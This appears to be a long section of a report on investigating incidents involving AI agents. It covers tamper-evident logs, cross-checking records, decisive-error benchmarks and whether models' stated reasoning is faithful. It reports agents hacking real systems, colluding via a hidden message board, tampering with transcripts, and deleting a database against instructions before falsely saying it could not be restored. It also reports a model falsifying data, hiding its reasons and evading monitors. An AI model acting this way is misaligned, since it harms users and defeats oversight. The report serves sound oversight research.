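Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call for Aegis, a gateway that checks each call and writes a signed, chained log entry. In a test of 1,000 calls, the delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. Aegis would add less than two seconds to a run of 200 calls, while the model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds for each response.

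That delay includes a network round trip and the policy check as well as logging. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured recording alone and found a median of about 48 microseconds per entry, compared with 20 microseconds for a plain log. About one entry in a hundred took 30 milliseconds or more, because the software was also completing a batch and signing its hash. In *AuditWeave* (2026), chained recording took 93 times as long as adding an item to a list in memory, but one processor core could still record about 44,600 events per second.

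In all three cases the developers measured their own software, mostly on artificial workloads. But even if the true delays were ten times longer, they would be small next to the time a model takes to respond. Storing sensitive content safely and paying people to examine it are likely to cost an organisation much more.

### False and missing entries

With a trusted outside hash, these methods show whether anyone has changed the covered entries. They do not prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the log includes everything the agent did. Investigators have found false entries in some agents' transcripts, and a chain of hashes would have protected those entries in the same way as true ones.

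A hash chain can be valid even if its entries are false, and a log can't show an event that nobody recorded. For this reason, Zhao treats completeness as a separate condition from integrity. An auditor has to test completeness against a record that the agent does not write and in which every relevant action must appear.

Records should therefore come from software outside the agent's control, and investigators should compare them with independent logs from other systems. Zhao illustrates the comparison with a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. The agent, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway each keep records.

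For one email, all three records agree. The server recorded the user's approval at 10:02:11, and four seconds later the mail gateway delivered an attachment with the same hash to the same recipient. For a second email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the server has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, this email alone disproves the firm's claim. For a third email, the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration, so nobody can tell whether the user approved it. To support its claim, the firm would have to match every email in the period to an approval.

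For the repository assistant, investigators could compare the gateway's entries with GitHub's log. A change in GitHub's log with no gateway entry suggests that the assistant, or someone with its token, bypassed the gateway. A gateway entry that reports a successful change missing from GitHub's log is probably false. This comparison works well for writes, but it would do little to confirm that the assistant had read a public issue, because GitHub's log may not show the read.

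An organisation can make the log harder to bypass by storing the GitHub token in the gateway that keeps the log. The assistant never has the token, so every call it makes to GitHub has to go through the gateway. This fails if the assistant can find another credential, which is one more reason to look for forgotten credentials during a permission review.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose a similar way to divide record-keeping for agents that work across several organisations. The user's software records requests and approvals, the agent records its actions and handoffs, and each service records what happened on its own systems. A shared identifier links these records. They also want a separate entry for every change in an agent's permissions, so that an auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any earlier time, which its current settings don't show.

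They acknowledge that their design does not solve the problem of a service refusing to record what happened, or of all the parties colluding. Collusion seems unlikely between rival companies, but it is a concern when one company runs the agent, the gateway and the service. A regulator or customer might then want an outside body to hold at least one of the logs.

### Draft standards for agent logs

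These records have no settled standard format. The documents by Sharif and by Kuehlewind and Birkholz are individual drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which lapse after six months unless renewed or replaced. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for recording an agent's exchanges with its users. Another individual draft proposes that an independent custodian hold the records and check the sequence for missing entries.

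Two formal standards cover AI systems in general. ISO/IEC 24970 sets requirements for logging events, and EN 18229-1 is a European standard intended to support the EU's AI Act. VDE, a German engineering association, says the draft of EN 18229-1 covers how to choose which events to log, among other topics, and refers to the ISO/IEC document. BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), published on 28 May, is the British version of that draft. Smith (2026) noted in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither standard was final in June. DIN, the German standards body, now lists the international document with a 2026 publication number on its *Artificial intelligence* project page, but still lists the European version as a final draft.

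An organisation that adopts one of these formats should check whether it records what its investigators will need to know. Sharif's format, for example, has twelve mandatory fields, but they don't include the model's version or the user who started the work. A log could follow the format exactly without showing whether the repository assistant changed its behaviour because its owner gave it a new task or because somebody had replaced its model.

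## Reconstructing what happened from logs

Even with a complete and trustworthy log, investigators have to find the relevant runs, put the actions in order, link what one agent did to what another did, and decide where things went wrong. One person could do this in an afternoon for a 20-step run of the repository assistant.

In 2026, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems. The same year, outside researchers studied a July incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents that the company had meant to keep apart communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

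### Finding the relevant runs

Anthropic began with about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought its models could have reached the internet. It relied on an AI agent to search them, and reported three incidents on 30 July. In August, while gathering transcripts for outside investigators, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

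Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including those from training runs and sub-agents. It first flagged the 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed all of these, which would have taken a person more than 70 years of full-time work at one minute each. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

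It is hard to say how many incidents such a search would miss. Claude saw only what the first stage had flagged. The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of all incidents would do the same about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than unfamiliar ones would be.

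The OpenAI investigation also started with too narrow a selection of transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search tends to miss agents that used the message board without attacking anyone. OpenAI later added transcripts of agents that had accessed the board, bringing the total to about 1,300.

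To estimate what was still missing, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had short gaps, so the collection captured only a bit over 90% of that activity. METR could check this because the board kept its own copy of every message. The check could not cover messages sent by other routes, which METR believes were a small minority.

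### Putting actions in order

Logs from different systems may show different times for the same event. Suppose the gateway that records the repository assistant's calls has a clock that runs 12 seconds fast. The gateway records the owner's approval of a code change at 09:41:58, and GitHub records the change at 09:41:55, so the assistant seems to have acted without approval. An investigator can test this by comparing several calls that appear in both logs. If the gateway's times are always about 12 seconds later than GitHub's, the owner approved the change at about 09:41:46, nine seconds before it was made.

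OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated the missing times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Some mistakes probably remained. For example, an automated search dated one agent's tampering with its own transcript to before the message board existed, which METR now thinks is wrong. Small errors hardly affect a graph of messages per hour, but they left METR unsure whether some agents had discovered a technique before or after another agent shared it.

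An event whose time is known from an independent source can help date the other events in the logs. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the attackers on 13 July, and the transcripts also showed the agents losing access then.

### Linking one agent's actions to another's

If the logs lack a shared identifier like the one described earlier, investigators have to infer the links from what the agents wrote. METR started with 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files. It reassembled these into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, then traced messages to the agents that had written and read them.

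*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) describes software that automates part of this work for smaller groups of agents. The software works backwards from the final result using handoffs, such as one agent assigning a task to another, and distinctive content that recurs, such as a number or a quoted phrase. It ignores anything that appears in more than about a quarter of a run's records, because common content could link almost any two steps.

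In the earlier purchasing example, a dishonest supplier hid false bank details in an email, and three agents passed them along until the company paid. The false account number would appear in the records of all three agents, so a search for it would lead from the payment back to the email. However, finding the same number in two agents' records suggests but doesn't prove that one got it from the other, since both could have read it in the same document.

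### Choosing the decisive error

With the actions in order, investigators can look for the mistake that mattered most. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. For a failed run, this is the step

t* = min { t : the run succeeds if the agent's mistake at step t is corrected }.

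In the purchasing example, the decisive error occurred when the intake agent copied the false details into the supplier's record. The approval agent could also have prevented the payment by checking those details, but its mistake came later. Choosing the earliest mistake as the decisive one is partly a convention, and the company might find the approval agent easier to fix.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does not count a mistake as the decisive error if an agent later repairs it. In one example, a group of agents was planning a trip, and at step 73 one of them began recording nightly hotel prices as the total for two nights. A later check corrected the food and activities budget but not the hotel price, so step 73 was still the decisive error. If an agent faithfully carries out a faulty instruction, the paper attributes the error to the step that gave the instruction.

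People often disagree about which step was decisive. Zhang, Feng and colleagues compared 310 pairs of judgements about long runs. The two annotators chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reported much better agreement. Its annotators' Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.91 on runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on coding runs averaging 120. The tasks and instructions differed, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from length alone. Some failures probably have several steps that could reasonably be called decisive.

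### How well software finds the decisive error

Finding these errors by hand is slow. Three experts needed about 84 hours to label the 184 failed multi-agent runs in Who&When, a dataset that Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in 2025. Automated methods reached at best 53.5% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% in identifying the exact step.

Another early benchmark, *TRAIL* (2025), used 148 records of agent runs. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), people had marked 841 errors in these records, and models were scored on identifying where each error occurred and what type it was. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

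Newer results on Who&When are considerably better. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Who&When's 126 shorter runs, where random guessing finds the right step about 12% of the time. The LongRCA runs are harder, averaging 156 steps. Zhang, Feng and colleagues used them to test RCTA, a method that picks out suspicious steps and compares them with earlier instructions.

| Runs tested | Model and method | Right agent | Exact step |
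|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all 184 | Best 2025 results | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, all 184 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 with CoLFA | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Who&When, 126 shorter runs | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | Not tested | 45.2–50.0% |
| LongRCA, all 1,140 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash with RCTA | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| LongRCA, sample of 200 | GPT-5.6 Sol with RCTA | 64.5% | 30.0% |
| LongRCA, sample of 200 | Kimi K3 with RCTA | 61.5% | 31.5% |

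How software presents the log can matter as much as the choice of model. Luo and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the Who&When logs. It found the exact step in 28.3% of runs when given each full log in one piece, and in 46.2% when their software had selected and organised the steps. In both cases the model also had the correct answer to the original task, which an investigator of a real incident may not have.

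The accuracy figures for naming the responsible agent overstate how well the methods work. On LongRCA, always blaming the role most often responsible in each group of tasks would be right 40.3% of the time, not far below RCTA's 51.1%. Exact-step scores understate performance because they give no credit for a near miss or for a reasonable choice that the annotators did not make.

An investigator could still use such a tool to decide where to start reading. RCTA's answer was within five steps of the decisive error in 37.4% of LongRCA runs, and reading five steps on either side of its answer would cover about 7% of an average run. That could save work when reviewing many minor failures, but the tool's answer is a poor basis for blaming a particular agent or its supplier.

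### Misleading scores on planted errors

*Who&When Pro* (2026) gets more certain labels by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then planting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset keeps only cases where the planted error makes the run fail. It has 12,326 failed runs, far more than people could label by hand.

Planting errors can leave other traces. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested a simple program on two of the agent systems in the dataset. The program reads the reasoning one step at a time and never compares steps. It found the planted error in 95% of runs from one system and 100% from the other. On the second system, GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2%. The agent's written reasoning usually stopped right after the planted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was 99.7% accurate.

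Models trained on these labels appear to have learned that shortcut. They scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9 points.

A separate dataset shows how this could mislead a buyer. A program that looked at the words of one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, at 50.3%. On failures that arose naturally, the program scored 20.0% and GPT-4.1 scored 54.5%. An organisation choosing a tool for investigations should therefore ask for the tool's results on natural failures, preferably those of the organisation's own agents.

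### AI models as log analysts

The METR and Redwood researchers could not read all their evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), and a person needs roughly 50 hours to read a million tokens. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often directed sub-agents, to look for patterns and select passages for people to read. This cost about $400,000 in model credits, or around $300 per transcript.

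METR calls these analysts "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a draft graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which were hard to check because both the evidence and the reports were hard to follow.

The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a harmless-looking description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR worries that its report may therefore describe the agents too charitably.

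Another weakness of GPT-5.6 Sol as an investigator was that it also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR saw no sign of lying in the model's analysis, but is not confident that it would have noticed any.

Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught its own incidents. Monitors that read the models' reasoning would have missed one of the three main incidents, because that reasoning led them to treat the systems under attack as simulated.

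A second analysis by another company's model might reduce this bias, though different models can miss the same things. Investigators could also test the analysts by mixing in transcripts whose contents the investigators already know, much as an organisation might test its permission reviewers. METR thinks a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI. METR's counts of messages and agents seem more reliable than its findings that a behaviour was rare, because an analyst that misses examples makes any behaviour look rarer than it is.

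### Access and independence

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and how they reasoned. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement did not cover whether similar incidents formed a pattern, how training had led to the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

METR interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but it could not search the company's systems itself. It also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either.

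Critics objected that three people had too little time and too narrow a scope. OpenAI itself reported that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. Critics also denied that the inquiry was independent, because OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, supplied the credits, and would decide whether to invite the investigators back.

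METR responds to some of this in the report. It took no payment other than the credits, and states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted. METR acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. It also notes that OpenAI extended a planned two-day visit to six days and provided much more data after METR identified gaps.

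The critics seem right about the scope, and METR lists most of the same omissions. On independence, the extra visits are good evidence that OpenAI cooperated, but it could have refused. Investigators with a legal right to the evidence would have less reason to consider a company's goodwill when they write.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports METR's view that investigators conducting a full inquiry should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

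METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents comes closer to this. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information.

### Why rerunning a prompt may not reproduce an action

Investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident even if they have access to the model. A model usually picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it calculates, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. If an agent had a 99% chance of repeating its earlier choice at each of 200 steps, it would repeat the whole run only about 13% of the time.

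Investigators can often turn off the random choice, but tiny rounding differences in the provider's computers may still change the result. The agent's surroundings may also have changed, for example if someone edited the issue that the repository assistant read or the provider updated the model. In the OpenAI incident, each agent was also reacting to messages from many others, so rerunning one agent alone would leave out much of what influenced it.

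One of Anthropic's incidents shows how much a model's behaviour in a single run can depend on chance. An internal research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real. Anthropic then reran the model from points in the same transcript, and it continued the attack in most of the new runs. Anyone who saw only the original run might have concluded that the model reliably stops in such situations. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs of one test, so its behaviour is much less likely to be a fluke.

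Failing to reproduce an action is weak evidence that the log is wrong. If an agent takes an action in 5% of runs, investigators who rerun it 20 times have a 36% chance of never seeing that action. They would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Chance also complicates the definition of a decisive error. If investigators correct one step, rerun the agent and see it succeed, it might have succeeded on a second try without the correction. They need to compare many runs with the correction to many without it. If the correction raises the success rate from 20% to 70%, the original step was an important mistake, even though some corrected runs still fail. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether correcting the steps their software identifies would make the agents succeed.

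## The agent's own account of its reasons

When an agent does something unexpected, the quickest way to look for a reason is to read what the model wrote at the time or ask it. Either gives a plain-language explanation within minutes. But the explanation can be convincing and still have little to do with what produced the action. This risk depends partly on when the model wrote the explanation and for whom.

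### Three kinds of stated reasoning

Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, distinguish between reasoning recorded while an agent works and explanations produced afterwards. Some organisations require an agent to log a reason before each action.

A model's *chain of thought* is the text it writes before it answers or calls a tool. Each token the model produces depends on the text so far, so what it writes can affect what it does next. But much of the model's processing never appears as text. For example, the repository assistant might open a private repository because of a planted instruction and write only that the repository looks relevant.

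A *reason logged before acting* is a short justification, such as "reading build.py to find the failing line", that the host software requires before it allows a tool call. The model writes it for a reader, so it may favour reasons that sound acceptable. It may also have chosen the action before writing the reason. But because the reason is logged before the action runs, the model cannot have adjusted it to fit the outcome.

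For an *answer given afterwards*, the model rereads the transcript, or whatever part of it the host still supplies, and writes a new explanation that fits. Another model could do much the same, and researchers disagree about whether the model that acted has any advantage in explaining its actions. If the organisation has replaced the model since the incident, a different model gives the answer.

### Planting a hint

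Researchers usually don't know the true cause of a model's answer, so they test faithfulness by supplying a cause themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is

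(changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all answers the hint changed).

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that such hints could change models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In early 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) recounts these results and extends the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

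Young asked each model 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them, or 69.7%. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear relationship to their size. The models often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules, including 79.4% of those that claimed to come from a stolen answer key. They acknowledged a professor's opinion in 53.9% of cases, and a claim that they had given the same answer before in only 35.5%.

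Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure for the same model. He attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. These figures therefore don't show that models have become much more faithful since 2025.

The measured rate of faithfulness also depends on the method of judging. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint, which gave a rate of 53.9% for the professor hint. A second method, which began by searching for telltale words, gave 97.3%. A word search would count a response as faithful if it mentioned the professor, even if the model then claimed to have worked out B independently.

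Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some of the answers may have changed by chance. The rates are useful for comparing models or hints within one study, but they are poor estimates of how often a company's own agent leaves out its reasons.

### Influences that arrive through tools

Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but an agent gets much of its information from tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared hints in both places in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They wrote questions on matters of opinion, such as a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and put the same material revealing the user's views in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. Some of this material summarized the user's views, and some was raw emails or browsing history from which the model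 had to infer them.

The researchers then counted answers that matched the user's views even though the chain of thought recorded no decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 open-weight models they tested, such answers were more common when the material came through a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points. They were also more common with raw material than with summaries in 28 of 30 comparisons.

The gap between tools and user messages may be partly an artefact. Answers matched the user's supposed views in only 43% to 58% of cases, and the researchers paired each question with both opposing views equally often, so some matches were probably coincidences. If models ignored more of what they read through tools, coincidences would make up a larger share of the tool matches, and in those cases the models would have had nothing to disclose.

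The result is still a concern for agents like the repository assistant, because an instruction planted in an issue also reaches the model through a tool. Gema and colleagues asked another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to detect tailored answers from eight of the models. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the chain of thought to the rest of the transcript raised its score by 0.01 to 0.02 when the material was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the material came through a tool.

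Telling an agent to attribute everything to a source may not fix this. When Gema and colleagues tried it, the gap between tools and user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about the user's message.

### Why the chain of thought is still worth reading

Hint tests may understate how useful the chain of thought is, because a model can switch to the hinted answer without writing anything down. It is harder to repair software or break into a computer system over hundreds of steps without writing down intermediate results and reading them back. If the model needs the text to complete the task, it can less easily leave out important information.

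There is good evidence that a model's chain of thought is informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which one model monitored another for misbehaviour and other properties. Monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final outputs, and they generally improved as the reasoning got longer.

The chain of thought can also distinguish a mistake from a knowing violation. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated security exercises in which it often asked the user's permission to do something. In 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, it had written in its chain of thought that the messages were automated. An investigator who saw only the actions might assume that Astra had mistaken the messages for approval.

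Anthropic used several methods to investigate its models' attacks on real systems. It trusts the chain of thought and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a sensible reason to start with them, but a weaker reason to use nothing else. Anthropic now regrets making strong early claims about what its models believed based only on what they had written.

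The argument that hard tasks force models to write down their reasons also has limits. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which argues for reading models' reasoning, warns that some dangerous tasks may need little reasoning, and that more capable models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Even when a model has to reason in writing to solve a problem, it may leave out something that influenced its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tests models on difficult medical cases that they cannot diagnose correctly without a chain of thought. The patient's sex strongly influenced the diagnosis, but the reasoning almost never mentioned that influence. An agent might similarly write out every step of a repair without recording why it chose one repository over another.

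### Shorter reasoning in newer models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that its chain of thought was less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chains of thought are shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the difference in usefulness largely disappeared when OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length.

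In two tests, OpenAI's changes to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a reason that looked independent of those changes. One test added a patient's opinion to a health question, and the other concerned destructive actions. This kind of omission is hard for an investigator to notice because the reasoning appears complete.

Astra can also do much more without a chain of thought than earlier models could. OpenAI found no sign that it could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the greatest risk is probably in tasks simple enough to do without written reasoning, which may well include reading one more private repository than necessary.

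Training can make a model's chain of thought less reliable. If developers reward reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning without changing what it does. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra. But Astra became better at controlling its chain of thought during training, and OpenAI is still investigating why.

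Rewarding only the outcome can also cause problems. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues' training led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Telling a model that someone will read its reasoning may also change what it writes. In one of OpenAI's tests, this notice sometimes led Astra to shorten its chain of thought enough to evade a monitor. Gema and colleagues found that a similar notice had only small effects, in both directions, on the open-weight models they tested. An organisation that gives its agent such a notice should probably compare transcripts from before and after adding it.

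OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. The decline in monitoring leaves investigators with less to read when Astra misbehaves, though it does not mean that Astra misbehaves more often, since OpenAI considers it better aligned than Sol overall.

### Hidden reasoning

Many organisations never see their agent's full chain of thought. Some providers withhold it, and others supply only a summary, which may omit details an investigator needs.

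Using a rough word search, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%, so a customer who kept only that model's final answers would have found no acknowledgement of the hint.

In the test with patients' opinions, Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, although its chain of thought was less revealing. Investigators should therefore read both the chain of thought and the final answer where they can.

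Hidden reasoning also limits outside research. Young tested only open-weight models, as did Gema and colleagues, so their results may not apply to the leading commercial models. Apollo Research could see Astra's chain of thought when testing it for deception, but could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's and had to use an older model for some comparisons. Much of the evidence about the reasoning of the most capable models therefore comes from the companies that sell them.

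### Asking the agent afterwards

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would disclose a reason that was in their chain of thought. They asked three open-weight models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and planted an instruction in the reasoning to leave out an obvious choice. Some of the planted sentences gave a plausible reason, for example that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. Others gave an extreme reason, hatred of humans.

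The models included the obvious choice over 99% of the time without the planted sentence, but usually left it out when the sentence was present. The researchers then asked the models why, and counted the answers that gave the planted reason as the model's own.

| Model | Admitted a plausible reason | Admitted an extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
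| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The other answers typically gave a respectable explanation, such as representing a range of fields. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 are probably too low, because Hao and colleagues appear to have asked the question even when the model had kept the obvious choice, which it did in 26% to 44% of runs. The models also had not written the planted sentence, so the test differs from asking about a reason of their own. But all three models disclosed the extreme reason much less often than the plausible one, and investigators most need to know about the discreditable reasons.

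Astra has shown similar behaviour without planted reasoning. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. When asked about this afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction.

Answers can also depend on how someone asks. Anthropic got different responses to "What's going on?" than to a direct question about whether the model was connected to the real internet. In the incident involving a malicious software package, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when told that the answer was private. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) says that a model's explanation can also vary between runs on the same input. Investigators should ask several times, using both neutral and pointed wording, and keep every answer. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is false, but agreement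 doesn't prove that they are true.

### How much explanations help

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It argues that a faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do in a similar case. If a model explains a heart disease diagnosis by the patient's age, an observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient.

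They tested 18 models on yes-or-no decisions about matters such as health, income and moral dilemmas. Other models predicted each model's decision in a similar case, first without its explanation and then with it. The measure of improvement is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, their accuracy has risen by 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30% of the possible gain. The actual results ranged from 11% to 37% of the possible gain, so even the best explanations left most of the wrong predictions uncorrected.

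About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor who read the explanation got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not actively intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

Mayne and colleagues also found that models' own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had made the same decision. They take this as a sign that a model has some special knowledge of itself. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's, using the same kind of data for both tasks. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the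 other model predicted its own.

The studies used different models and tasks, so both findings could be right. Neither study tested an agent explaining a long run. For now, investigators should probably treat an agent's later explanation as a suggestion about what to check, much as they would treat another model's reading of the same transcript.

### The deleted database at Replit

An incident in July 2025 shows which parts of an agent's explanation reviewers can check against records. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his public account, the agent deleted his live database although he had told it to make no more changes. It then wrote that it had panicked after seeing empty query results, and that the deleted data could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and restored the data.

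An investigator with full records could test most of what the agent wrote:

| Statement | What would test it |
|---|---|
| It deleted the data | The database's own log |
| It had instructions to change nothing | The user's messages in the transcript |
| It had seen empty query results | The tool outputs in the transcript |
| The data could not be restored | An attempt to restore the data |
| It had panicked | Nothing in the records |

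The claim about restoring the data could have done the most further harm, since a user who believed it might not have tried to recover the data. It was also easy to disprove. The claim about panic is the only one that offers a motive, and no log entry could confirm or refute it. Models learn from human writing, in which people often explain mistakes this way, so the word "panicked" is weak evidence of anything that happened inside the model. It would be more useful for investigators to try to find out by experiment whether the agent would have deleted the database if the queries had returned normal results.

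### Reasons logged before an action

FINOS, a foundation that develops open-source software and standards for financial firms, offers guidance in *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability* on how much of an agent's reasoning to keep. FINOS describes four tiers of record-keeping and asks organisations to document which tier they chose for each use and why.

| Tier | What the organisation keeps | Where FINOS suggests it |
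|---|---|---|
| 0 | Basic security events, such as logins and refused access | Low-stakes work that people check |
| 1 | Prompts, data sources, tool calls and outcomes | Moderate stakes; development and testing |
| 2 | Tier 1, plus reasons written before tool calls | Customer-facing decisions; significant business impact |
| 3 | Tier 2, plus full context and tamper-evident storage | High-risk transactions; fully autonomous systems |

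Tier 1 is meant to show what happened but doesn't have to show why, and Tier 0 may show neither. FINOS suggests Tier 0 for software development with code reviews, which could include the repository assistant, because the risk of leaking data from the logs may outweigh their value. But a code review covers only the changes an agent proposes. If the assistant read a private repository and published what it found in a comment, no reviewer would have seen the comment beforehand, and the host would have kept almost no records to investigate.

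Tier 1 is more useful than its description suggests. FINOS wants enough detail to reproduce a problem in a test environment. If the organisation keeps the prompts and tool outputs, investigators can check an agent's later statements against them and try changing one input at a time. They can then investigate why an agent acted even if it never gave a reason.

Tier 2 also records the agent's stated reason before each tool call. This costs more because the model writes more text, but it gives reviewers something to compare with the action. If the repository assistant logs "reading issue 12 to summarise it" and the call opens a different repository, software can flag the mismatch immediately. A match is much weaker evidence than a mismatch, since the model may have written an acceptable reason for something it was going to do anyway.

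An agent can also carry out the decision it stated even when that decision doesn't follow from the reasons it gave. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) finds that agents generally carry out the decisions they state, but often fail to draw the right conclusion from their own reasoning. A reviewer who checks only whether the agent did what it said would miss these reasoning errors.

In the same paper, the measured rate of mismatches between stated and actual decisions differed about tenfold depending on whether the software inferred the decision from free text or read it from an explicit tag. An organisation that logs reasons should therefore record the decision in its own field.

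Requiring an agent to give reasons may also change what it does. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites studies in which asking models for explanations made their answers less accurate. An organisation should therefore require reasons both when it tests its agent and when it reruns an incident.

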